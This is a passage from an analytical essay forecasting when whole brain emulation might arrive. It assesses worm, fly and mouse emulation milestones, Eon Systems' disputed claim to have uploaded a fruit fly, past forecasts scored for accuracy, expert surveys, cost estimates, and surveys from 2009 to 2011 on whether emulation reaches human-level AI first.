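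If validation is the bottleneck, the arrival of emulation could be hard to recognise, because somebody might have a working method years before anyone can prove that it works. The Carboncopies Foundation hopes to speed up the proof with its Brain Emulation Challenge, in which researchers try to reconstruct artificial brains whose workings the organisers already know. It cites as a precedent ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures that helped image recognition improve quickly. The comparison has limits, because an artificial brain contains only the biology its designers thought to include. The Foundation also has an interest in calling validation the bottleneck, since it runs the contest.

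If neuroscience is the last capability to arrive, a related prize could give some warning. Aspirational Neuroscience, which the Foundation helps run, offers $100,000 for decoding a non-trivial memory, or another learned function, from a static map of synapses. By December 2025 it had given smaller awards for promising papers, but nobody had won the main prize. A win would be good evidence that a brain's structure can reveal what it has learned, although the organisers are still working out what should count as non-trivial.

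The rules for how synapses change may be even harder to work out. Today's methods of imaging whole circuits in full detail destroy the tissue, so researchers can't use them to compare the same synapse before and after a day of learning. They can grow neurons in a dish, stimulate them and examine different ones at different times, but nobody knows how many measurements would be enough. At $100 each, a million measurements would cost $100 million and a hundred million would cost $10 billion.

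If researchers find these rules last, emulation could arrive in two stages. Models with frozen synapses would come first and would be a visible warning. The second stage could be much faster, because researchers could add the rules to every model they had already built.

### Why arrival could still be slow

The strongest reason to doubt a sudden arrival is that the three capabilities affect one another. Sandberg's model draws the times for scanning and neuroscience separately, except for their shared starting date. But few funders would pay billions of dollars to scan a human brain before someone had shown that a scan could be turned into a working model. Sandberg and Bostrom say that slow progress in one area can hold back others by reducing demand for their results. A breakthrough in neuroscience might therefore start the expensive part of scanning, which would take years.

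Sandberg's model sets no limit on the scanning budget. Since a human scan would need tens of thousands of microscopes at today's speeds, the model's 8% estimate for scanning arriving last is probably too low. A laboratory could surprise the world with a human emulation only if a suitable scan already existed or scanning had become far cheaper.

Testing also takes time. Checking that an emulation still learns normally after a month takes at least a month if the emulation runs in real time, and more than eight years if it runs at a hundredth of that speed. Sandberg and Bostrom's plan includes emulating large mammals before humans, partly to see how well memories and skills survive and partly for safety. A reckless project could skip that step, but it would have more trouble convincing people that its emulation worked.

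Schons thinks the first fly or fish-larva emulations could arrive within years, and his optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s. The gap is about two decades, even though he expects researchers to scale up much the same technologies.

None of these delays would slow copying once a good human emulation existed. If computing had become cheap while researchers were still scanning and testing, two decades of visible progress could end with thousands of affordable emulations within a year of the first. At present, that seems more likely than a small laboratory emulating a human without warning, especially if level 4 is detailed enough.

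## Using worm, fly and mouse milestones as early signs

Most of the visible progress before a human emulation would be on animals. Sandberg and Bostrom list six milestones, from one piece of a nervous system to a person.

| Milestone | What would count | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Partial emulation | A working model of one circuit, such as a retina, built from scans of real tissue | Arguably met for part of the fly's visual system |
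| Worm | A complete emulation of *C. elegans* or another animal with a fixed set of neurons | Not met |
| Invertebrate with learning | An insect or snail that learns, and ideally remembers what it learned before the scan | Not met, though researchers have the fly's full wiring |
| Small mammal | A mouse or rat | Not met, with about 0.2% of a mouse brain densely mapped |
| Large mammal | An animal that keeps its individual memories and skills | Not met |
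| Human | An emulated person who can interact with others | Not met |

The best candidate for a partial emulation is Lappalainen and colleagues' 2024 model of how fruit flies see motion. As Zanichelli and colleagues describe it, the team took the wiring from electron microscope images and extended it to about 45,000 neurons. The images didn't show how strongly each type of synapse acts or how quickly each type of neuron responds, so the team got those numbers by training the model to detect motion in film clips. The model reproduced known properties of visual neurons, including the direction of movement that certain types respond to most strongly.

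This avoids the problem of functional inference when researchers already know what a circuit does. But the method gives all neurons of one type the same properties, so it can't recover what a particular fly has learned.

### The worm

John White's team published the worm's wiring in 1986, after tracing it by hand through images of five worms. Researchers have since produced about ten more maps. Nobody has turned any of these maps into an emulation that neuroscientists accept.

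A 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk proposes a test for a successful worm emulation. The simulated worm, on a simulated dish, should behave as a real one does, react the same way to a poke or a flash of light, and not drift further from the real animal's behavior over time.

The model closest to passing is BAAIWorm, from 2024. It includes detailed versions of 136 of the worm's 302 neurons and a simulated body whose movements change what the worm senses. It crawls in a realistic zigzag towards an attractive chemical, but real worms also learn, sleep, and search for lost food. The team could check only five of the neurons against electrical recordings. Because they adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled that of real worms, the resemblance is weak evidence that the synapses are right.

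Simeon and colleagues instead trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without modelling the biology. The networks could predict activity for up to about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues report that extending this to 180 time steps, about two minutes, would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. At 16 minutes per worm, the session length in one recent experiment, that is 2,240 hours of imaging, which one microscope running six hours a day could complete in about a year. The estimate extrapolates a trend to about thirty times the existing data, and the result would still be a simulation. But it suggests that researchers could feasibly collect at least some of the missing data.

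### Scoring the worm forecasts of 2011

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to attempting an invertebrate emulation immediately, in a passage quoted by Fight Aging!'s *A Preliminary Roadmap to Whole Brain Emulation*. The programmer Jeff Kaufman looked for successful worm projects in *Looking At Progress On C. elegans* (2011), a post on the forum LessWrong. He found three attempts at a complete simulation, none of which had got far, and only sixteen researchers who seemed to have worked on the problem.

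David Dalrymple, then starting a worm project called Nemaload at MIT, replied that he expected to finish in two to three years. He said he would be "Extremely Suprised" (his spelling) if the problem were still open in 2020. Another reader asked for a prediction precise enough to register, and the discussion led to the two probabilities in the table below, which Dalrymple then defended.

| Forecast | Probability | Outcome |
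|---|---|---|
| Dalrymple: complete functional simulation by June 2014 | 76% | Wrong |
| Dalrymple: the same by January 2020 | 99.8% | Wrong |
| A commenter: no worm emulation by 2015 | 90% | Right |
| Kaufman: worm solved in about ten more years | None given | Wrong |
| Kaufman: human emulation probably hundreds of years away | None given | Not yet due |

The Brier score squares the gap between a forecast probability and the outcome, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst. Dalrymple's forecasts score 0.58 and 0.996, and the commenter's scores 0.01. Dalrymple had given only a 0.16% chance that the worm would be hard enough to take eight years. He admitted that he was probably committing the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take. According to Asterisk, he abandoned Nemaload in 2012.

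Dalrymple knew roughly what was missing but still got the date badly wrong. He compared a connectome to a circuit diagram with all the component symbols removed, leaving only the wires. To fill in the components, he wanted to switch individual neurons on and off thousands of times and record how the rest responded. Haspel and colleagues proposed a similar programme in 2023, and The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) still presents the worm as the test bed for a "first actual attempt".

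Kaufman's estimate of "hundreds of years" had no better basis. He assumed that emulating the worm would take 35 years in all, and guessed that this was about 1% of the innovation needed to emulate a person, which gives 3,500 years. He then divided by ten because he expected early successes to attract more people to the work. He said the error bars were very wide.

### The chance of a worm by 2030

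In December 2024, forecasters on the Metaculus question *By 2030, will C. elegans be uploaded* (2020) gave a 30% chance that somebody would upload the worm to the satisfaction of top computational neuroscientists. By October 2025, 115 forecasters put the chance at 33% under the reworded title *Before 2030, will C. elegans be uploaded*.

That looks too high. Laplace's rule of succession gives a starting estimate for something that people have tried for n years without success. The chance of success within the next m years is

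1 − (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

If we count from the first serious plans in 1997, n = 29 and the chance over the next three years is 9%. If we count only from 2011, when the OpenWorm project began, the chance is 16%. Better tools are a reason to raise these estimates, but there is little sign of the large, coordinated project that would use them.

A forecast on a narrower question supports a lower figure. In 2023, sixteen forecasters on Metaculus' *Assuming the neuronal input-output FRO is funded by 2025* (2023) gave a 25% chance that, by 2031, a model would predict what every worm neuron does when an experimenter stimulates one of them. An FRO, or focused research organisation, is a temporary non-profit set up for one large technical project. The forecast was conditional on someone funding one for this work by 2025, but in September 2023 Zanichelli and colleagues reported that no FRO dedicated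 to the worm existed.

### The fly model and the fly in the video

In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the adult fruit fly's brain with more than 127,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, gradually leaks charge, and fires when it reaches a threshold. The connectome provides the number of synapses between each pair of neurons. Software predicts which chemical messenger each neuron releases, and the model uses that prediction to set whether the neuron excites or inhibits others.

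The team had to fit only one number, the strength of a single synapse, and used the same value throughout the brain. They chose it so that when sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fired at about 80% of its maximum rate.

They then activated taste neurons and antennal touch neurons in the model to see which others responded, and silenced neurons to see which ones mattered. For comparison, they imaged activity in real flies, silenced neurons genetically, and activated others with light. The model was right on 91% of 164 predictions. This is a strong result for a model with one fitted number, and it shows that we can learn more about function from wiring than Dalrymple's comparison implies.

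The tests covered a small part of what a fly does, though. They concentrated on feeding and antennal grooming, two circuits that researchers already understood well, and the team had used the feeding circuit to set the model's free parameter. The 91% is the share of correct predictions about chosen neurons and behaviours, not the share of the brain's activity that the model reproduces. The model's neurons stay silent until stimulated, and it leaves out gap junctions (direct electrical links between neurons), most effects of neuromodulators, and learning. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, say that nobody has yet simulated a whole fly brain with normal spontaneous activity.

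In March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu works, released a video of a virtual fly that walks to food, stops to clean itself, and eats. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly."

Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes something more modest. Sensory events in the virtual world activate neurons in Shiu's model. Every 15 milliseconds, software reads the activity of a few of the neurons that carry commands from brain to body (a real fly has more than 1,000) and converts it into instructions such as turning or grooming. Controllers already trained to imitate real flies then move the legs. The team chose the conversions between brain and body by hand. The virtual fly's visual neurons have little effect on what it does, and it can't learn.

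Eon Systems' website nevertheless advertised "No hand-coded behaviors. No machine learning." According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Kenneth Hayworth, who advises the company, said he had told it not to announce an uploaded fly without very good evidence.

The body is the main problem with treating the video as evidence. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a few rules telling the body when to groom, feed or walk would produce much the same video. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* goes further, arguing that even a random signal could pass for fly behaviour once the body's controllers had smoothed it.

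Eon could test this by scrambling the model's wiring and leaving the body alone. If the fly still groomed and fed at the right moments, the wiring would contribute very little. If it stopped, the wiring would at least be selecting the right behaviour. Eon reports no such comparison in its account, so the video mainly shows that engineers can connect existing brain and body models in a loop.

The Carboncopies Foundation suggests harder tests, which a trained body can't pass by itself. A fly has an internal compass, a ring of neurons whose activity follows the direction the fly is facing. An emulation should have the same compass activity, respond differently as its internal state changes, and have the memories of the individual fly that researchers scanned.

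### The mouse

For mice, the nearest dates are targets for scanning and tracing the brain's wiring. The American programme aims to map a thirtieth of a brain by 2028, and Schons hopes for a full map by about 2031. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a whole mouse brain, imaged at a resolution of 10 nanometres, would fill about one exabyte. In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will a exascale volume of connectome be mapped* (2021) gave a 58% chance that somebody would publish a map of that size by June 2031, though only 27 people had answered.

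Eon wants to go much faster and complete a mouse emulation within two years, according to TechYes' *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer*. In March 2026 Eon said on its website that it had scanned 1.81 cubic millimetres of mouse brain and was adding one cubic millimetre a month. A mouse brain is about 440 cubic millimetres, so at that rate the scan alone would take 36 years. Scanning about 18 times faster would finish the scan in two years, but leave no time to trace the neurons or build the model. The target doesn't look credible, even though Eon says its scanning is getting faster.

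A finished mouse connectome would also lack the nearly complete recordings of neural activity that researchers can collect from smaller animals. The largest mouse recordings cover about a million neurons, little more than 1% of the brain, at two images a second. This kind of imaging reaches a depth of only about three-quarters of a millimetre, according to Asterisk. Researchers will have to infer how the remaining neurons function, and they can check such inferences properly only in animals small enough to record almost completely. Without progress on worms, fish or flies, a mouse connectome would bring a mouse emulation only slightly closer.

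### What the worm's failure shows

Pessimists argue that if neuroscientists can't emulate the worm, they must be very far from emulating a person. The worm is tiny and transparent, its wiring has been available for forty years, and a cheap computer can run a model of it. Kaufman added that the methods that eventually work on the worm may not work on a human brain, which is opaque, rewires itself, and learns far more.

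But for most of those forty years nobody had the tools. Researchers first used light to control worm neurons in 2005. Much better calcium indicators, proteins that glow when a neuron is active, arrived between 2013 and 2015. A reliable way to tell almost every neuron apart by colour came only in 2021. So the early failures are weak evidence of how hard the problem is with today's methods.

Money was also short. Stephen Larson, who helped found OpenWorm, complained in the 2011 thread that government agencies had little interest in paying for the necessary measurements. Researchers have still not recorded 90% of a worm's neurons at once, and poor funding becomes a weaker excuse each year because the experiments are now fairly cheap.

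A rough calculation shows how much the failure should matter. Suppose someone gave human emulation a 20% chance of arriving by 2070 before considering the worm. They think the failure so far was 80% likely if emulation will arrive by then, and 95% likely if it won't. Bayes' rule lowers their estimate to

0.20 × 0.80 / (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 17%.

Suppose a well-funded team records and perturbs every neuron for years and still can't produce a working model. If that failure is 30% likely in the first case and 75% likely in the second, the estimate falls from 20% to 9%. These probabilities are only illustrative, but an attempt with the right tools would be far more informative than decades of work without them.

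Worms are also hard to study and emulate for reasons unrelated to their number of neurons. Many of their neurons send graded signals instead of spikes. Their bodies bend constantly, which makes neurons hard to track, and their tough skin blocks many of the stains used in expansion microscopy. Worms also rely heavily on neuropeptides, chemical signals that travel outside synapses. When Randi and colleagues measured how signals pass between 23,433 pairs of worm neurons, the results often differed from predictions based on the wiring.

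An accepted emulation of a fish or fly could arrive before one of a worm. A larval zebrafish has about 100,000 neurons, more than 300 times as many as a worm, yet researchers have recorded from roughly 80% of its brain, compared with about half of the worm's neurons. Researchers have also used the fly's wiring to predict its feeding and grooming surprisingly well.

One reader of the criticism of Eon suggested that small errors might matter less in larger brains, because many neurons in a network of a hundred thousand are interchangeable, while each neuron in a network of a hundred has a specialised job. Another reader replied that a tiny dose of LSD changes the activity of an entire human brain. Random errors may cancel out, but leaving out one signalling pathway affects every neuron that uses it. A model with that flaw could pass many tests and then fail when the missing pathway became important.

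This disagreement affects how much warning a worm emulation would give. If the hard part is understanding individual cells, as one commenter argued in 2011, a worm emulation would come late and emulations of larger animals could follow quickly. If size, learning and individual differences cause most of the difficulty, emulations of larger animals would come long after the worm.

A worm emulation would be a more dependable early sign if computing were the limit, because forecasters could then use price trends to estimate roughly when each larger brain would follow. If knowledge were the limit, one discovery might work in several species at once, so anyone who waits for a worm emulation before taking the technology seriously could lose much of the warning.

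### Which results should move a forecast

The table ranks possible results by how much each should change the forecast of someone who gives human emulation a 20% chance of arriving by 2070. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20% chance is odds of 0.25. The multipliers are rough judgements and assume that independent researchers confirm the result within about ten years.

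| Rank | Result | Multiply the odds by | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An emulated mouse shows a memory that the original learned before its scan | 10 | 71% |
| 2 | An emulated fly or other invertebrate does the same | 4 | 50% |
| 3 | A model built only from one animal's scan predicts activity recorded while that animal was alive | 3 | 43% |
| 4 | A worm or fish model predicts how every neuron responds to new combinations of stimulation and silencing | 2 | 33% |
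| 5 | A team publishes a complete, proofread mouse connectome | 1.5 | 27% |
| 6 | A worm or fish model predicts several minutes of undisturbed activity in held-out recordings, which its builders did not use | 1.25 | 24% |
| 7 | A virtual animal behaves naturally in a body already trained to move | 1 | 20% |

Memory ranks highest because it tests the scan, the inferred synapses and whether the copy matches the individual animal, all at once. The experimenters should train some animals and not others, without telling the team building the emulations which are which. Otherwise the builders could adjust a generic model until it gave the expected response.

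Correctly predicting the effects of perturbation is a stronger sign of progress than predicting undisturbed activity. A model that matches a recording for the wrong reasons is unlikely to predict what happens when researchers silence three neurons that have never been silenced together. The predictions also have to cover most of the nervous system, because success on a few well-studied circuits would add little to what Shiu's team showed in 2024.

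These results overlap, so multiplying all the numbers together would count some of the evidence twice. An emulated fly that keeps its memories would already imply much of what the third and fourth results would show. A result should also move the forecast much less if it comes late. Emulating a trained fly in 2030 would leave forty years to emulate a human by 2070, but doing so in 2060 would leave only ten.

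## Reading the expert estimates made since 2020

Recent published dates for a human emulation run from the late 2040s to 2125. They come from a survey of neuroscientists, from Schons and organisations close to his research, and from forecasting websites. Some of these sources overlap, and their definitions of emulation vary.

### The survey of neuroscientists

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists, mainly about how brains store long-term memories. Between August and October 2024 they emailed researchers who had published on engrams, the physical traces that memories leave in the brain, and researchers who had presented work at COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience.

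| | Engram researchers | COSYNE neuroscientists |
|---|---|---|
| Working email addresses | 273 | 3,830 |
| Reward for finishing | $75 | $20 |
| Responses | 33 (12.1%) | 279 (7.3%) |
| Finished the survey | 25 | 205 |

The 312 respondents include 82 who stopped partway. The questions about emulation dates were in the fifth of six sections, so probably closer to 230 people answered them, nearly nine in ten of them from COSYNE.

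These low response rates are less of a concern because the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, which gave emulation enthusiasts no special reason to reply.

The survey defined a whole brain emulation as a digital brain that copies the original's internal causal structure so closely that its behaviour is "indistinguishable from the biological version on which it was based". Respondents then gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that somebody would have emulated at least one member of each species. These are the median answers:

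| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The 125 years between the first and last dates for human emulation reflect how unsure a typical respondent was, not how much respondents disagreed with one another. About one in ten respondents gave human emulation less than a 10% chance of ever happening.

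The date of 2125 is approximate because respondents had to pick from a list that ran in ten-year steps from 2025 to 2095, then jumped to 2125, 2150, 2200 and "Never". Anyone whose estimate fell between about 2110 and 2137 should have picked 2125, the closest option.

### Doubts about feasibility

The same respondents were much less confident about whether emulation is possible in principle. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked them to imagine having a complete structural map of one animal's brain and recordings of brain activity from other members of its species. The respondents' median estimate of the chance that this would be enough to reproduce the mapped animal's long-term memory behaviour was 40%. With detailed recordings from the mapped animal itself, the estimate rose to 62%.

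The 62% estimate is hard to reconcile with a 90% chance of a human emulation by 2200. The medians may come from different people, and some respondents may have expected researchers to find other kinds of data. Some also commented that the word "emulation" was ambiguous. But many may have assumed emulation was feasible when they gave dates. If so, and if they would put the chance that it is feasible at roughly 62%, the overall chance of a human emulation by 2125 falls from 50% to 31%, and the chance by 2075 from 10% to about 6%.

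Respondents also disagreed about how much detail a scan has to capture. Most (70.5%) agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths. A majority also thought that reading out a memory would require knowing the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules. These views are compatible because molecules such as receptors help set a synapse's strength. But today's connectomes don't include this molecular information, which is one reason to expect a later date.

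The survey found no clear link between expertise and views on extracting memories. Engram researchers gave a median chance of 30% that an ideally preserved brain would hold enough information to decode some long-term memories, compared with 50% among the COSYNE group. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few engram researchers the survey could easily have missed a real one. People's ratings of their own knowledge of memory, brain preservation or neural modelling did not predict their answers either. Because these comparisons concern memories, they are only weak evidence that specialists would agree with other neuroscientists about dates.

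### Schons's dates and what they would cost

The executive summary of the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues gives no date for a human emulation. The dates people associate with the report come from Schons, who led the project. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, which he published in October 2025, gives optimistic and conservative dates. His 2026 essay repeats most of them and adds costs for mouse and human emulations.

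| Brain | Optimistic date | Optimistic cost | If things go less well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly or larval fish | 3 to 8 years away | About $100 million | No figure |
| Mouse | Mid-2030s | About $1 billion | 10 to 20 years later, 10 times the cost |
| Human, generic | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars | 20 to 50 years later, 10 times the cost |

Schons's less optimistic dates for a human emulation therefore run from the late 2060s to the late 2090s. His optimistic dates assume generous funding and no major setbacks, and his mouse and human dates are conditional on first emulating a small animal successfully. He describes the dates as guesses informed by trends and by conversations with dozens of experts.

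His budget for an insect leaves out some of the hardest work. It allows $25 million for 50 whole-brain recordings, $50 million for the matching connectomes, $1 million for a connectome with molecular labels, $10 million for a virtual body and related experiments, and $15 million in reserve. His definition of a faithful emulation includes learning and the interaction of neuromodulators, but he says both will probably need extra experiments whose cost he can't guess. So the $100 million is closer to a minimum than to a central estimate.

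Schons wants two other programmes to succeed before anyone starts on a human brain. Tracing neurons without human proofreaders would cost $5 million to $50 million, and testing functional inference $50 million to $100 million. The insect programme brings the total to between $155 million and $250 million. He thinks all three could be finished within ten years.

### The step that the mouse date depends on

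Schons expects it to take 20 to 50 years, and possibly much longer, to develop technology that can record a whole mouse brain at the level of single neurons. A mouse emulation in the mid-2030s would have to rely on functional inference instead, an approach he calls speculative and says might fail entirely.

He plans to train software on tissue that researchers have both recorded and mapped. They would record two cubic millimetres of each animal's brain for about ten hours, which gives 20 "mm³-hours" of data per animal. Nobody knows how much data the software would need, but he mentions 100, 1,000 and 10,000 mm³-hours as possibilities. He hopes the cost will fall to between $0.5 million and $5 million per cubic millimetre.

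| Data needed (mm³-hours) | Animals | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | $5 million to $50 million |
| 1,000 | 50 | $50 million to $500 million |
| 10,000 | 500 | $500 million to $5 billion |

In the worst of these cases, the training data alone could cost five times his whole optimistic budget for a mouse. The MICrONS project made the first attempt at such a dataset, mapping one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex for about $100 million, so the table already assumes that prices fall at least 20-fold.

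### From a mouse to a human

A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain. If emulating a mouse brain costs $1 billion and the cost per neuron stays the same, emulating a human brain will cost $1.2 trillion. To bring that down to between $20 billion and $50 billion, the cost per neuron has to fall by a factor of 24 to 60.

If costs halve every two years, as in Moore's law, the required cost reduction takes 9 to 12 years, so a mouse emulation in 2035 would be followed by a human one between 2044 and 2047. Schons's optimistic dates are consistent with each other on this assumption. But the cost of reconstructing a neuron has so far fallen tenfold only about every 17 years. At that rate, the same reduction takes 24 to 30 years, and the human emulation would arrive between about 2059 and 2065.

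Automatic proofreading and cheaper microscopes may speed up the trend, and much therefore depends on whether they do. Schons estimates that a first human connectome would cost about $100 billion at current prices for microscopes and storage. That is more than his budget for the entire emulation, which would be enough only if costs fell a long way first.

### Statements from people close to the work

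In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research non-profit in Seattle, published an article that puts full emulations of a zebrafish and a fruit fly three to eight years away and a human one "likely a few decades away". This isn't a separate estimate, because the article is about the 2025 report, Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute helped write that report, and the article's range for small animals matches the one Schons had already given.

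The article also claims that scientists now see human emulation as a question of "when, not if". The neuroscientist survey doesn't support that, since its median respondent gave only a 62% chance that even very good data from an animal would be enough to emulate it.

Companies and non-profits that build the tools tend to give the most optimistic estimates, and these are for mice rather than people. Schons reports that leading figures behind the protein barcodes developed at E11 Bio, a non-profit, think several mouse connectomes might be produced in three years for $150 million. His own budget is about $200 million for the first and $300 million to $500 million for several, although he says optimistic assumptions could halve it. Eon Systems is more ambitious still, with a two-year target for a complete mouse emulation. Both organisations benefit if funders believe these goals are close.

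Few of these people are independent of one another. Eon's Philip Shiu is another co-author of the report, and the experts Zanichelli and colleagues consulted include Eon's chief executive and one of its advisers. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) says everyone in the field "could fit in a single workshop room". When several of them give similar dates, it is better to count those dates as one informed opinion.

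### The forecasting sites

As of late October 2025, 173 forecasters on Metaculus gave a median date of November 2073 for the first full emulation of a human brain. The forecast's range, as displayed earlier that month beside Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route to human-level digital* (2016), was January 2042 to 2207. Metaculus normally displays the middle half of a forecast, so the community gave about a 25% chance of an emulation by early 2042 and a 25% chance of none by 2207.

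Small changes in the median mean very little. In mid-September it had been March 2073, with the same number of forecasters. Metaculus' *If a whole human brain is successfully emulated by 2100* (2019) is about the largest number of people uploaded in any five-year period. Its median went from 82,500 to 74,900, then to 93,700, within about six weeks, with 52 forecasters throughout.

A tiny play-money market, *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?*, stood at 38% in December 2025. That is surprisingly high, given that Schons's optimistic date is only a few years before the deadline. One commenter on the market, who has published two papers on emulation, wrote that he had become much more pessimistic about emulation arriving before AGI. If AGI comes before 2053, nobody will find out whether 38% was a good estimate, so traders have little reason to correct it.

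### Why the dates are so far apart

| Source | Who gave the estimate | What has to exist | Date for a human | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | Neuroscientists, about 230 of whom finished | A copy that behaves indistinguishably from its original | 2125 (10% by 2075, 90% by 2200) | None stated |
| Schons | One researcher who consulted many experts | A generic human brain model | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later | Large budgets, success with a small animal first |
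| Allen Institute | A research institute, drawing on the 2025 report | A model that behaves as a brain does, for the same reasons | "A few decades away" | Very large budgets |
| Metaculus | 173 self-selected forecasters | A human brain emulated "in full" | November 2073 | None, so AI may help |
| *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?* | A few traders | A scanned brain whose emulation appears to behave like a human brain | 38% before 2053 | No AGI first |

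The survey has the most demanding definition of whole brain emulation in the table, and Schons's generic model would not meet it. Stanford's planned digital twin is not in the table because it would be a simulation rather than an emulation, and The Transmitter reports doubts about whether even that is useful or feasible. According to The Brighter Side of News, Ruohan Zhang's team at Warwick suggests comparing brain models by how much biological measurement constrains them instead of by their number of neurons. A forecaster could use the same test to decide whether two dates refer to similar achievements.

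Schons estimates when whole brain emulation could arrive if somebody funds it, whereas the neuroscientists also had to predict whether anybody would. By his figures, about $8 billion went to basic neuroscience worldwide over ten years, excluding medical research on the brain. One human emulation would cost several times as much, so the difference in funding assumptions alone could account for decades of the gap between the estimates.

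Metaculus forecasters gave only a 1% chance that emulation would be the first route to human-level digital intelligence, so their 25% chance of an emulation by 2042 makes much more sense if they expect AI to help build it. The survey question didn't mention AI, so some respondents may have assumed ordinary scientific progress. Schons expects AI to greatly speed up some steps but doubts that the gains will multiply across the whole process, because much of the work involves physically handling tissue.

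People who think emulation is absurd rarely join a team studying it or forecast its date on a website. The survey reached more of them. Respondents' own estimates of the chance that memories would survive preservation correlated strongly (0.76) with their guesses about their colleagues' answers. But the actual answers varied widely, with clusters near 10% and 75%, so many respondents were wrong about how far others agreed with them, and one scientist's account of what "the field" believes is poor evidence.

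Neuroscientists aren't necessarily good at predicting when technology will arrive, either. In *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, Mineault (2026) looked back at essays from 2014 in which researchers imagined the field's future, and concluded, among other things, that "We are very bad at predicting exponential technology". Misjudging exponential technology can make a forecast too late as well as too early.

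### Comparing Schons with the survey

Schons's optimistic date and the survey's median are more than 75 years apart. To compare them fairly, we can convert both into the chance of the survey's event, a copy of a particular person's brain, by 2075. The survey's estimate is 10%, or about 6% if respondents took feasibility for granted.

Schons gives dates without probabilities, so they need some interpretation. Suppose that, if his conditions hold, there is a 10% chance of a human emulation by 2048 and a 90% chance by 2098, the end of his conservative range. If the chance rises steadily in between, by 2075 it is

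10% + 80% × (27/50) = 53%.

That still assumes that functional inference works and that the money arrives. For the first, we can borrow the survey's 40%, the median chance that a structural map of one brain plus recordings from others would be enough. Those are roughly the data that researchers could hope to have for a human. The 40% also refers to a copy that keeps the original's memories, so it allows for the stricter definition. For the money, suppose there is a 50% chance that funders spend tens of billions of dollars in time. The estimate becomes

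53% × 40% × 50% = 11%.

On these assumptions, most of the apparent disagreement disappears. But the funding figure is a guess. A figure of 80% would give a result of 17%, and 20% would give 4%. If Schons already allowed for slow funding in his later dates, the calculation includes that delay twice, and the result should be closer to 21%. If 2048 is his median and not an early date, the result rises from 11% to 14%.

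The same method doesn't reconcile the survey with Metaculus, because neither makes its date conditional on funding. Metaculus forecasters give about a 50% chance of an emulation by 2075, while the neuroscientists give 10%. A looser definition of emulation might explain part of that gap, but the main reason is probably that the two groups expect different amounts of help from AI.

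## Reading the surveys on which route reaches human-level AI first

Predicting when emulation will arrive isn't enough to tell whether it will come before human-level AI. Three surveys between 2009 and 2013 included more direct questions about the route to human-level AI. Most respondents worked on AI or attended conferences about it, and only one survey listed emulation as a possible form for the first human-level machine.

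### Twenty-one people at a conference in 2009

The earliest of the three is Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel's *How long until human-level AI?* (2011). In March 2009 they surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference in Washington for researchers who want to build artificial general intelligence. Seventeen of them were actively doing AI research.

AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* describes a question about which software paradigm the first AGIs would use. Respondents could choose an "integrative design" that combined several techniques, or one of seven single techniques, such as neural networks, evolutionary learning or a large hand-written knowledge base. A strong majority favoured an integrative design. Emulation wasn't an option, so the result can't show how many respondents expected it.

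*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), a magazine summary of the survey, reports a separate question about whether it would be best to emulate the human brain as closely as possible. It gives no count of the answers. A count would show only which approach respondents recommended, and they may have expected a different one to reach human-level AI first.

One respondent argued that a machine capable of powerful, creative thought would probably be easier to make than one that imitates a human mind, with its boredom, wandering attention and sexual interests. That is a good reason not to program such traits into an AI, but a weaker argument against emulation, which would copy them from a brain scan without anyone having to design them.

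### A three-way split in 2011

On 16 January 2011, Sandberg and Bostrom surveyed participants at a machine intelligence conference run by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They collected 35 paper questionnaires, a response rate of about 41%, and reported the results in *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011). They defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that can substitute for people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills.

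The survey's fifth question was "How similar will the first human-level machine intelligence be to the human brain?" The 32 people who answered circled whichever of three options they thought most likely.

| Option | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely close to biology (whole brain emulation or "uploading") | 8 | 25% |
| Substantially inspired by biology | 12 | 37.5% |
| Completely artificial, as planes are to birds | 12 | 37.5% |

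This is the closest any of the three surveys came to asking which route arrives first, and a quarter of the answers favored emulation. But Sandberg and Bostrom point out that this result is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. Even if the 32 respondents had been a random sample, the share of the wider population choosing emulation could have been anywhere from about 13% to 42%.

The 25% is the share of respondents who chose emulation, not the group's estimate of the chance that it comes first. Someone who gave emulation a 34% chance and the other options 33% each would have circled the same answer as someone who was certain of it. The published counts therefore fit any average probability from about 8% to about 62%. The low figure assumes that the eight who chose emulation gave it just over a one-in-three chance and everyone else thought it impossible. The high figure assumes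 that the eight were certain and everyone else gave it almost 50%.

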